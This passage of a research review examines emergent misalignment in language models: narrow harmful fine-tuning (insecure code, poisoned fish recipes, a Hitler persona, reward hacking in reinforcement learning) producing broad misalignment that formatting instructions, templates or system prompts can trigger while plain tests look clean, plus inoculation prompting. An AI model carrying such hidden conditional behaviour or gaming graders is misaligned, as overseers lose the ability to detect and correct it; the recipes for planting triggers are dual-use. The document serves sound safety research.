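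Brinton and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Xhosa, a language with relatively little training text. Some runs used paired Xhosa and English sentences, while others used unpaired text that was 80% Xhosa. If translation relies on shared features, improving a model's Xhosa should improve its translation into English even without paired sentences. In Llama, unpaired text raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 16.84 to 24.81, and paired text raised it to 24.88. Unpaired text thus produced 99% of the gain from paired text in Llama, and 73% in the smaller TinyAya-3B.

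This is good evidence that translation reuses general-purpose language components, but weaker evidence for shared features, because the same attention head could carry an English-specific feature in one sentence and a Turkish-specific one in another. The experiments also began with models that had already learned many languages, so they do not show how the sharing arose. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that paired text in the original training may have been necessary.

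### Two copies of English

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing develops on its own. They trained models from scratch on two "languages" that were both English and differed only in how every token was numbered. Token 512 in one copy, for example, was token 66,048 in the other. Grammar, meaning and word frequencies were identical.

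They then added invented facts to the training text, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy, in varied wording. To measure sharing, they fitted

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

and took 100 × β_B/β_A as the score, averaged over both directions. At 100%, reading a fact in the other language is as useful as reading it in the language of the test. At zero it is useless. Small negative scores reflect noise.

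| Training condition | Model size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English, separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English, separate tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| Matching tokens share 20% of their embedding | 360 million | 8.6% |
| Matching tokens share 50% of their embedding | 360 million | 82.7% |
| Matching tokens start identical, then train freely | 360 million | 78.6% |
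| Same tokens in both copies, with different meanings | 360 million | −2.6% |
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Arabic written in English tokens | 360 million | 12.6% |

(An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model.)

The models shared almost no knowledge between two copies of the same language, even at 7 billion parameters. Gaber and colleagues found that the two sets of embeddings had similar structure, and that a linear transformation could largely align them. But matching tokens were not close to each other and the models did not learn to connect them, so similar structure was not enough for the models to share knowledge between the copies.

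Shared tokens helped only when they had the same meaning in both languages. Gaber and colleagues wrote Arabic in English tokens by replacing each word with its dictionary translation, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. Shuffling the dictionary reduced the score from 12.6% to 3.0%, and spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%. Even with the correct dictionary, most of the knowledge did not transfer, so separate tokens explain only part of the failure to transfer.

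The 7-billion-parameter result may not hold for released models of that size. Gaber and colleagues trained on roughly the amount of text that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers usually train released models on much more, and the longer training might build connections that these runs did not. The result does not directly contradict the translation results, since a model can process two languages with the same machinery and still store a particular fact in a form that it can retrieve in only one of them.

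### A shared solution that training does not find

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used the same duplication method with up to eight copies of English, in models with about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. They call the resulting separation compartmentalization, and it slowed training. With eight copies, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy in predicting text.

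The models could represent a shared solution, but ordinary training from a random start did not reach one. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start, training was as efficient as with a single copy. They also trained a model on one copy, duplicated its token embeddings, and recovered its performance with about 2% more training.

Adding translations to the training data soon taught the models to translate between copies almost perfectly, but in most conditions it did not make them better at predicting ordinary text in either copy. In a 15-million-parameter model, translations reduced the harm that separation did to prediction only with eight copies, or with six when training strongly penalised large weights. At about 1 billion parameters with eight copies, translations helped when they made up half of the data but not when they made up a quarter. Howe and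 Wingate have no explanation for the threshold, and they ran most of these conditions only once.

Separation also occurs within one language. Howe and Wingate wrote facts about 15,000 invented people both as short biographies and as questions with answers. A 35-million-parameter model trained only on the biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in biographical form. Adding the question-and-answer versions to the training data reduced this to 18.8%, although the model answered the questions almost perfectly. Giving the two formats separate tokens raised biographical completion to 51.5%. The model was too small for both versions of the facts, and shared tokens made them compete for capacity.

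### When a model learns to tell languages apart

A model is more likely to keep two languages separate if it learns to distinguish them before it learns the facts. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* with models of about 2 million parameters, using invented languages and facts about where and when people were born and died. All the models they compared recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, and it was high only when the model represented the same fact similarly in both languages.

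Two properties of the data made separation more likely. One was a stronger association between the language of a text and the answer. For example, Spanish cities appear more often in Spanish text, so recognising Spanish improves a guess about a birthplace. Blum and colleagues added the same new facts to two datasets, but distributed them so that each city appeared equally often in every language in one dataset and less equally in the other. Transfer was better in the balanced dataset.

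The other property was how easily the model could recognise the language. Blum and colleagues made the language harder to recognise by feeding in single letters instead of whole words, and transfer improved. When they then wrote one language in capitals, which made it easy to recognise again, transfer fell.

Unlike the copies of English, their languages shared tokens for names, cities and years. These shared tokens may have linked the two languages, which would help explain why some of the models transferred facts without any parallel text. Blum and colleagues also found that four recent open models gave answers more consistent with their English ones in languages that share more vocabulary with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. Languages with a common vocabulary are often related in other ways, so this correlation alone does not show that the shared tokens are responsible.

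### The same subspace, but different directions

Two domains can depend on the same part of a model's activation space and still use it differently. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained a one-layer model on arithmetic modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, in two languages with no shared tokens.

With addition alone, the answers in both languages occupied nearly the same eight-dimensional subspace, with an overlap of 0.944, against 0.211 for random subspaces. When Riemenschneider and Frank found this subspace using one language and removed it while the model worked in the other, accuracy fell by 98.9 percentage points. Removing a subspace taken from a separately trained model lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. But the directions for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine of 0.015, so the direction for 7 in one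 language was essentially unrelated to the direction for 7 in the other.

A model can match the numbers wrongly across languages and still add correctly in both, because addition modulo 113 does not determine which number is which. Doubling every number, for example, turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is also true, and the same holds for every other sum. There are 12,656 such relabellings. Subtraction fixes the position of zero, because any number minus itself is zero. Choosing the larger of two numbers fixes all of them. Doubling would turn max(3, 57) = 57 into max(6, 1) = 1, which is false.

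Riemenschneider and Frank then trained a classifier in one language to recognise a particular result and tested it in the other, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Operations learned in both languages | Subspace overlap | Cosine of matching numbers | Transfer of "is it 0?" | Transfer of "is it 1?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.944 | 0.015 | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Addition, taught as two separate tasks | 0.928 | 0.003 | 49.0% | 54.5% |
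| Addition and subtraction | 0.855 | 0.039 | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and choosing the larger number | 0.924 | 0.843 | 77.8% | 77.2% |

Transfer followed the alignment of particular numbers, not the overlap of the subspaces. This is a reason for caution about ablation experiments that remove a group of directions at once, because they can damage behaviour in two domains even if no single direction has the same role in both.

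The experiment also shows that relations between things can connect two languages that share no tokens. But the two copies of English shared every relation, and the models still did not connect them. Riemenschneider and Frank say that training may not find the right match even when the relations identify it.

### What this implies for trained behaviour

Similarity between two domains is therefore a poor basis for predicting transfer. Transfer seems to depend on a connection the model already uses, such as tokens with the same meaning in both domains or a link that earlier training has built. Medical and financial questions in English share most of their everyday words, and usually the whole prompt template, so they are much closer to the copies with shared embeddings than to those with separate tokens.

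Most of these experiments concern facts learned during initial training, whereas fine-tuning usually begins with features that already exist. A general behaviour may also need less exact alignment than a fact. Recalling what Cultramive sells requires the right company and product, but giving careless advice requires only something like "be careless". This may be why a direction that controls refusal in English can also work in other languages.

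If Blum and colleagues' findings extend to fine-tuning, a behaviour should stay more confined to its domain when that domain is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer, as in the linear example with good cooking answers. Neither result shows how strong the effect would be in a large model.

### Features that detect and features that produce

The feature for "primary" mentioned earlier responded to a word but had little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* calls such features *input features* and distinguishes them from *output features*, which make particular tokens more likely. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the vocabulary tokens its direction points to. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those vocabulary tokens.

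Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. One late feature had an input score of zero but made the model write about a girl with messy hair. Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled the success of steering, while discarding random ones made no significant difference.

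The distinction also appears when several models use one set of features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four models from different developers, each with about 1 billion parameters. Each model had its own mappings into and out of a common dictionary of 32,768 features. The dictionary retained 96.6% of the explained variance that separate autoencoders achieved. For 88 of 90 selected features, descriptions written separately for each model, based on its activations, named the same concept.

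Features that responded to similar inputs in different models were less similar in their effects. When Ognev and colleagues amplified the same feature in two models and compared the 30 tokens it promoted most, the typical overlap was 19%. Mismatched features had no overlap. The 19% probably understates the similarity because translations don't count as overlap. For example, a geology feature promoted English words in one model and their Chinese equivalents in another.

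They also steered each model with 12 of the features. Several broad topics, including geology and religion, appeared more often in the text as the steering strength increased, while random features of the same size had almost no effect. Features that detected particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not work at any strength. The sample contained very few of these features, but the result agrees with the findings in Gemma 2.

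Training can still give a detector an effect on the model's behaviour. In the linear example, amplifying the medical feature would have changed nothing before training but would have pushed the model towards bad advice afterwards. So a steering test on the original model can miss a feature that affects the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

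## Chat templates, system prompts and output formats as carriers of trained behaviour

Questions from different domains usually share a wrapper, such as a chat template or system prompt, which could carry a trained behaviour from one domain to another. Researchers can test this by keeping the question and changing only the wrapper, either when they query a trained model or in the training data. The first test shows whether the model's behaviour depends on the wrapper, and the second shows whether the wrapper affects what the model learns. Both tests need a control model without the harmful training, because an odd format might lead any model to give odd answers.

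### The name of the speaker

Betley and colleagues examined the effect of the template's speaker labels in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no chat training. They fine-tuned it on insecure or secure code, with a template that called the two speakers either "User" and "Assistant" or "User_1" and "User_2". The shares of misaligned answers were:

| Fine-tuning data | User_1 and User_2 | User and Assistant |
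|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Insecure code | 5.6% | 58.2% |

Calling the author of insecure code an assistant made misaligned answers about ten times as common. The same change with secure code shifted the rate of misaligned answers by one percentage point, so the label has little effect by itself.

The interpretation depends on whether the labels changed in training, in testing or in both. Betley and colleagues state on a conference poster that the template changed during fine-tuning, but they don't specify the labels in the test prompts there or in their slides. If every test prompt used "Assistant", the low rate of misalignment in the models trained with "User_2" shows that the behaviour mostly did not transfer to a speaker label absent from their fine-tuning. If the test labels matched the training labels, misalignment was rare even in the template used for training.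 The word "assistant" must then have affected how far the behaviour spread, perhaps because base models are trained on text about assistants who help with many subjects, whereas "User_2" could be anyone. Testing each model under both sets of labels would distinguish between these explanations.

The 58.2% is not comparable with the 20% for GPT-4o. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), base models fine-tuned on code answered every question with more code. The researchers therefore placed each question inside a small web application written with Flask, a Python framework, and raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95. Some answers were still hard to classify, such as a line of web code that displays "join my cult", which is both insecure code and a misaligned answer. The label experiment probably followed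 the same procedure, in which case every test prompt also contained a strong coding cue.

Other evidence indicates that the form of the training data matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned models on human-written documents and on synthetic instruction-response pairs derived from the same content. The pairs produced emergent misalignment, but the documents did not do so reliably. The pairs differed from the documents in both their question-and-answer structure and their model-written phrasing, so either could be responsible. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the strength of the effect changes significantly with the format of the training data.

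### Output formats that resemble the training data

Number sequences are useful for studying format because they have almost nothing else in common with questions about boredom or marriage. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences with a system prompt instructing it to be evil and misaligned. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences, which often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911.

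*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* tested eight of these models on the usual eight questions in three forms (its supplement gives the exact wording). The first was the plain question, and the second added an instruction to answer with a comma-separated list of three to seven words. The third kept that instruction and also placed a few random numbers before the question, as in the training data. Misalignment was strongest in the third form. Models trained on sequences that GPT-4o had written with no system prompt, or with a helpful one, showed almost no misalignment in any form. The format therefore brought out behaviour learned from the "evil" sequences and did not produce bad answers by itself.

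The same team asked models trained on insecure code to answer in code-like formats. Requesting JSON or a Python string raised misalignment in GPT-4o, and the Python format also raised it in weaker models that had shown none on the plain questions. Dubiński and colleagues report an increase of 20% to 65% for GPT-4o when the prompt evokes coding.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two families of open models, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. After fine-tuning on several narrow datasets, the models usually gave their least aligned answers to plain questions rather than to versions with JSON or a template. Many of the datasets consisted of prose advice about medicine, money or cars, which a plain question resembles more than a request for JSON does. If this resemblance explains the result, the two findings agree, and code-like formats matter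 only when the harmful training data looked like code. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on insecure code. This explanation predicts the reverse pattern for those models, so comparing formats within each dataset would test it.

Li and colleagues' results support the more general idea that trained behaviour transfers more strongly to prompts that resemble the training prompts. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation before harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more malicious for closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompts can be close because they share a format or because they share a subject, and the correlation does not separate the two.

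### Mixing insecure code with benign chat

Developers can try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing harmful examples with a larger number of good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested what misalignment remains after this mixing. They took user prompts from a public set of chat conversations, had GPT-4.1 write good answers, and mixed these with the insecure-code dataset in proportions from 0% to 100%. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture, with three training runs for most of them.

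The model answered each of the eight standard questions 100 times, with and without a system prompt that required it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The prompt contained no request for harmful content.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
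| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The good examples almost eliminated misalignment on plain questions, even when they made up only a tenth of the data. They reduced misalignment under the Python format much less. For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% barely changed the misalignment rate under that format. Some misalignment remained even in models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code.

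This is broadly what the linear example predicts. The good answers reduce the weight on the ordinary chat wrapper, but none of them contains a Python template, so they do not directly weaken the link between code and bad behaviour. The amount of harmful data that appears safe therefore depends on the test prompt. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixture to produce emergent misalignment. A much smaller share was enough with a different test format.

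Dubiński and colleagues raised misalignment with three other coding cues. They embedded the questions in a Flask program, turned them into a Python variable for the model to fill in, or added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note usually had a smaller effect than the two templates. This suggests that layout may matter more than the topic of programming, although the templates also resembled the training data more closely in other ways.

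The averages hide differences between questions. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers after training on some intermediate mixtures than on mixtures with a higher share of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models for each of three mixtures to check such patterns, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. A developer therefore can't assume that a smaller share of harmful data makes every answer safer. The team also found conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, after training it on benign data mixed with insecure code or with bad security advice.

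### Benign training after the harmful training

Misalignment can persist under a particular format even when good examples come last in training. Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good chat examples. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o was almost completely aligned on plain questions. Under the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the format. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same format.

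The remaining effect is small. The three training runs were tested on 800 answers each, so 0.41% is about ten of the 2,400 answers. In the model that the team examined more closely, these answers came from only two of the eight questions. The experiment is good evidence that a test with plain questions can come out clean and still miss something, but it gives little evidence of how much such a test misses.

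The size of the improvement is more surprising. In the linear example, the code feature would keep its weight of ½ during the later chat training, so at least half of the behaviour should survive under a code format. GPT-4o retained far less. A misaligned answer may require a score above some threshold, in which case halving the score could eliminate most such answers. Or the later training may have changed something that both chat and code prompts rely on, such as a representation of the assistant's character.

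### Poisonous fish recipes

In the mixtures of code and chat, the harmful and benign examples differed in both subject and form. To test whether subject alone can act as the cue, Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes that all had the same form. Recipes for fish and seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, while the others were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data.

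The team then asked each standard question in two versions, one ordinary and one with a maritime theme. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% to one wanting to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, matched the original model's.

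The behaviour spread more widely in GPT-4.1. Even with 10% poisonous recipes, the model gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it gave more as the proportion rose.

The fish experiment shows that a behaviour can depend on a subject and still appear in answers that have nothing to do with cooking. The maritime theme is part of the question, so the experiment does not test the wrapper. Some paired questions also differed in substance. For example, any model may well answer a question about ruling the world differently from one about ruling all fish and the oceans.

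### Chat and agentic tasks after production training

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar division in a more realistic setting. The models had learned to exploit flaws in their graders during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave them further safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat, with a reward that reflected human preferences.

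Dubiński and colleagues recount that misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests but persisted in agentic tasks, where a model works over several steps and may use tools. Up to 70% of the earlier effect remained on some of these agentic tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

Safety training that covers only chat could produce this pattern the same way benign chat data did in the mixtures. But an agentic task differs from a chat question in length, available tools and opportunities to do harm, as well as in its wrapper. The wrapper may contribute to the gap, but comparing the two kinds of task cannot show how much. To measure this, researchers would need to give the model the same request and tools under a chat system prompt and an agentic one.

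### Personas and advice behind a formatting instruction

A formatting instruction can control a model's whole persona. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that Betley and others built in 2025. It contains 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions include the same instruction to write the answer between a start marker and an end marker.

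After this training, the model normally calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well. When Dubiński and colleagues added the formatting instruction, 31% of the model's answers to a question about its name contained "Hitler", and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. None of the training answers about composers or food is harmful on its own, so the model must have combined the facts into a character and linked that character to the format.

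The 3,000 ordinary examples could have taught the model when not to use the persona. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether such a contrast is necessary. Saxena fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical answers. Every prompt ended with an instruction to respond within start and end tags, and every answer followed it. The models then answered the standard questions with and without the instruction:

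| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Models trained on harmful data without the tags gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. The instruction therefore confined the behaviour almost completely, even though the models had seen no good examples. Adding benign medical answers to the training data made little difference. Inoculation prompting also adds the same text to every harmful example, but that text asks for the unwanted behaviour.

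The linear example does not predict such complete confinement, because the ordinary wrapper should receive some of the weight too. The instruction may be a much stronger feature. The tags in the answers may also be responsible, because training made harmful text more likely after an opening tag, and the model is unlikely to write one without the instruction. Researchers could test this by omitting the instruction and starting the model's answer with the tag.

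Saxena argues that the models responded to the meaning of the instruction, not its exact wording. In Qwen, the original instruction produced 21.8% misaligned answers, while two paraphrases produced 11.2% and 10.0%. Another Qwen model was trained on harmful examples whose prompts asked it to begin with "it looks like a duck". It gave 17.5% misaligned answers with that phrase and 23.8% with one about a duck quacking. But the paraphrases still named the tags, and the altered phrase still mentioned a duck. The results therefore rule out an exact match to the whole instruction as the trigger, but don't show whether the models responded to its meaning or to a few distinctive tokens.

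The instruction confined misalignment less effectively after training on financial advice. Without the instruction, 6.25% to 16.25% of answers were misaligned after financial training, compared with 1.25% to 2.5% after training on dangerous sports advice. Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return are harder to isolate because they occur throughout general knowledge. The comparison may rest on few answers. Saxena describes samples of 400, but all the reported rates for finance and sport are multiples of 1.25%, which is what samples of 80 would give, and 2.5% of 80 is only two answers.

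### A default line that nobody chose as a cue

Text added by a chat template can become a cue by accident. One researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 of the benign chat examples from Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, intending it as an aligned control. The researcher did not specify a system prompt, so Qwen's template added its default one, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", to every training example.

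The researcher later asked 26 questions with the full default prompt, then with only its second sentence, which tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. Three training runs gave similar results:

| Model | With the Qwen sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, second run | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, third run | 5.36% | 1.68% |

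The original model behaved equally well with and without the sentence, so the fine-tuning introduced the difference. But the effect is small, and part of it may reflect poorer writing. In the first run, 83% of answers were coherent enough to count when the sentence was present, compared with 97% when it was absent. If incoherent answers are included in the total, the rates are 3.5% with the sentence and 1.9% without it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual evaluations can confuse misalignment with a loss of capability.

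The eight standard questions alone would not have revealed the effect, as their average rate differed by only 0.04 percentage points. Nearly all of the effect came from 18 questions the researcher had added, mostly requests for practical advice. One was whether to borrow on a credit card to buy more of a falling stock. With the Qwen sentence present, the fine-tuned model sometimes recommended borrowing if the stock already made up most of the user's savings, when a further loss would do the most harm.

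It is unclear why benign examples caused any misalignment. GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the final answer in each conversation, so some less careful earlier answers remained in the training data. The fine-tuning may also have weakened Qwen's existing safety training. It is also unclear whether the model responded to the idea of being Qwen or just to a sentence it had seen 10,000 times. Changing the model named in the sentence, or replacing the whole sentence with a meaningless one of the same length, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

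Whatever the answer, the practical risk is that a developer who leaves the system prompt blank in both training and testing never notices that the template has filled it in. Accidental cues of this kind could also arise in commercial models, whose training data comes from many sources with different formats.

### Which experiments isolate the wrapper

The experiments support different conclusions because they changed different things:

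| Experiment | What changed between conditions | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker labels | Labels in training, and perhaps also in testing | Effect of the wrapper on learning, possibly mixed with its effect at test time |
| Number-list, JSON and Python formats | Text around the same question | Causal effect of the wrapper |
| Insecure code mixed with or followed by benign chat | Python-format system prompt | Causal effect of the wrapper |
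| Hitler persona and harmful advice in tags | Formatting instruction | Causal effect of the wrapper |
| Qwen default line | One sentence of the system prompt | Causal effect of the wrapper |
| Fish recipes | Theme of the question | Effect of the subject, with some changes in what the question asks |
| Chat and agentic tests after production training | The whole task | A difference between contexts, with no single cause isolated |

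In the rows marked as causal, researchers gave the same model the same question and changed only the surrounding text, so that text must have caused the difference in behaviour. This identifies the cue but not the feature it activates. A request for a Python string might activate a feature for code, for a careless programmer, or for anything else the harmful examples had in common.

### Patching the whole prompt

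Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, intervened on a model's activations, though they were not studying wrappers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and penalised changes in a small set of sparse autoencoder latents at layer 20 of 32 that could increase or reduce misalignment. The penalty worked well at first, but misalignment returned when training continued. In the model they examined, it reached about 32% of answers after two passes through the data. They used patching to find where in the network it had returned.

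In the first test, they ran the original and misaligned models on the same prompt. At one layer of the misaligned model, they replaced the activations for every prompt token with the original model's, then let the misaligned model write its answer without further changes. They repeated this for each layer. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later one, and no patch made the answers incoherent.

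Ustaomeroglu and Qu call this weak but consistent evidence that the earlier layers prepare the misaligned behaviour while the model reads the prompt. But a patch at an early layer also changes the prompt's activations in every later layer, so early patches might have larger effects partly because they alter more of the computation than late patches do.

In the second test, the researchers left the prompt alone and patched layer 20 at each token of the answer as the model wrote it. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The last 12 layers still had their fine-tuned weights, so they could not produce the misalignment without a signal already present by layer 20.

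In the first test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu patched activations in the part of the input they call the "prefix" and observed a change in behaviour. This is causal evidence, but the prefix is the whole prompt, including the user's question as well as the chat template around it. The test therefore cannot separate the template's contribution from the question's.

A more specific version would patch only the wrapper's tokens in one run and only the question's tokens in another. This would not separate their effects perfectly, because the template tokens after the question can carry information about it. The wrapper tokens before the question contain no such information, since the model processes them without access to later tokens. Patching only those earlier tokens would therefore be the cleanest test of whether the wrapper itself carries the behaviour, provided that a control patch of the same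 size elsewhere in the prompt had less effect.

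## What happens when the same prompt is added to every training example

Saxena's formatting instruction and Qwen's default line became cues because they appeared in every training example. Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. A developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show an unwanted behaviour, then uses the model without that instruction. Researchers can also use the method to test how a shared prefix changes what a model learns, because they can choose the added text freely.

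### How inoculation prompting works

The method, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested on several kinds of data, has five steps:

1. Take a dataset whose answers show an unwanted trait, perhaps alongside a wanted one.
2. Write a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait.
3. Put this prompt before every example that shows the trait, leaving the questions and answers as they are.
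4. Fine-tune the model as usual.
5. Remove the prompt before testing or using the model.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" came before every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect. The method also worked when only half the answers had the unwanted trait. After training on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, with the Spanish prompt added only to the Spanish ones, the model reliably answered in French.

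Tan and colleagues then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploit a scoring rule, and unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three cases, the prompt almost eliminated broad misalignment, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a 75% to 90% reduction in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, Claude Mythos Preview.

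### Two explanations for the effect

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour unsurprising (the *reduced-learning* explanation). If the model already tends to give bad answers when given the prompt, its error on the training examples is small, so training changes the weights little.

Alternatively, the model may learn the behaviour but show it mainly when the prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this *conditionalization*. They define a trait as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is substantially stronger with that pattern than with a diverse set of prompts that lack it.

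The earlier linear example can represent both explanations. Suppose the added prompt is another feature with a value of 1, so a medical training question now has three active features: the wrapper, the medical subject and the added prompt. If the added prompt is a neutral sentence, all the weights start at zero and each active feature ends with a weight of ⅓. If it asks for bad advice, the original model may already score 0.8 under it. Training then has to supply only the remaining 0.2, which it divides equally among the three features. A cooking question in the usual wrapper would score as follows:

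| Text added during training | Trained model, text removed | Trained model, text present | Original model, text present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | – |
| Neutral sentence | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Request for bad advice | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.8 |

The neutral sentence reduces the spread only through conditionalization, by taking some of the weight that the wrapper would otherwise have received. The request for bad advice also does this, but it works mostly by reducing how much the model learns.

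One test is whether a neutral sentence suppresses the behaviour. If it does, reduced learning cannot be the whole explanation. Another is whether restoring the prompt brings the behaviour back, but researchers also need to know how the original model behaves under the same prompt. A score of 0.93 is weaker evidence of a hidden behaviour if the original model scored 0.8.

### Replacing the prompt with neutral text or paraphrases

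Tan and colleagues' controls favour the reduced-learning explanation. When they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice or errors in the code suppressed misalignment. A similarly worded placebo that did not mention errors had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless trigger string. Small changes in wording also mattered. Prompts containing "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" was noticeably less effective.

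In a more direct test, researchers first gave neutral prompts a meaning by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the system prompt. Afterwards the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. The fine-tuning prompt was identical in both runs, so its effect depended on what the model had already learned to associate with Alice. In a similar experiment where Alice spoke in capitals, the prompt had a weaker effect.

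Riché and Warncke found more evidence for conditionalization. They recreated seven published set-ups, generally with weaker models, and added irrelevant sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" to the training examples. In the three set-ups that measured emergent misalignment, some of these sentences suppressed it moderately. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread further. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" was enough to lower the misalignment measured after training on insecure code and on the scoring-rule data.

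They also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, which still ask for the unwanted trait but give the model less fixed text to use as a cue. Paraphrasing often restored wanted traits that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but usually brought back some of the unwanted trait too. With insecure code, it removed the benefit of inoculation completely.

Riché and Warncke conclude that when inoculation prompting works well, most of its effect comes from genuine inoculation, and that the contribution of conditionalization depends on the set-up. They could not measure the two contributions separately because paraphrasing may also interfere with inoculation. Each result came from a single training run, so small differences between prompts are not reliable.

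The two studies disagree about whether irrelevant text can suppress misalignment from insecure code. Both results may be right, because only one of Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts suppressed misalignment significantly, and the two studies used different models. As with confounded features, some texts may be much stronger cues than others.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a low-rank adapter trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it during fine-tuning with its weights frozen, then removed it. Across nine set-ups, this adapter suppressed the trait more than one trained on an unrelated trait. The unrelated adapter still helped in several set-ups, but a random adapter of the same size made almost no difference. Attaching the adapter for the unwanted trait also lowered the model's error at the start of training, as it must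 if the reduced-learning explanation is correct.

### How much misalignment the models learn

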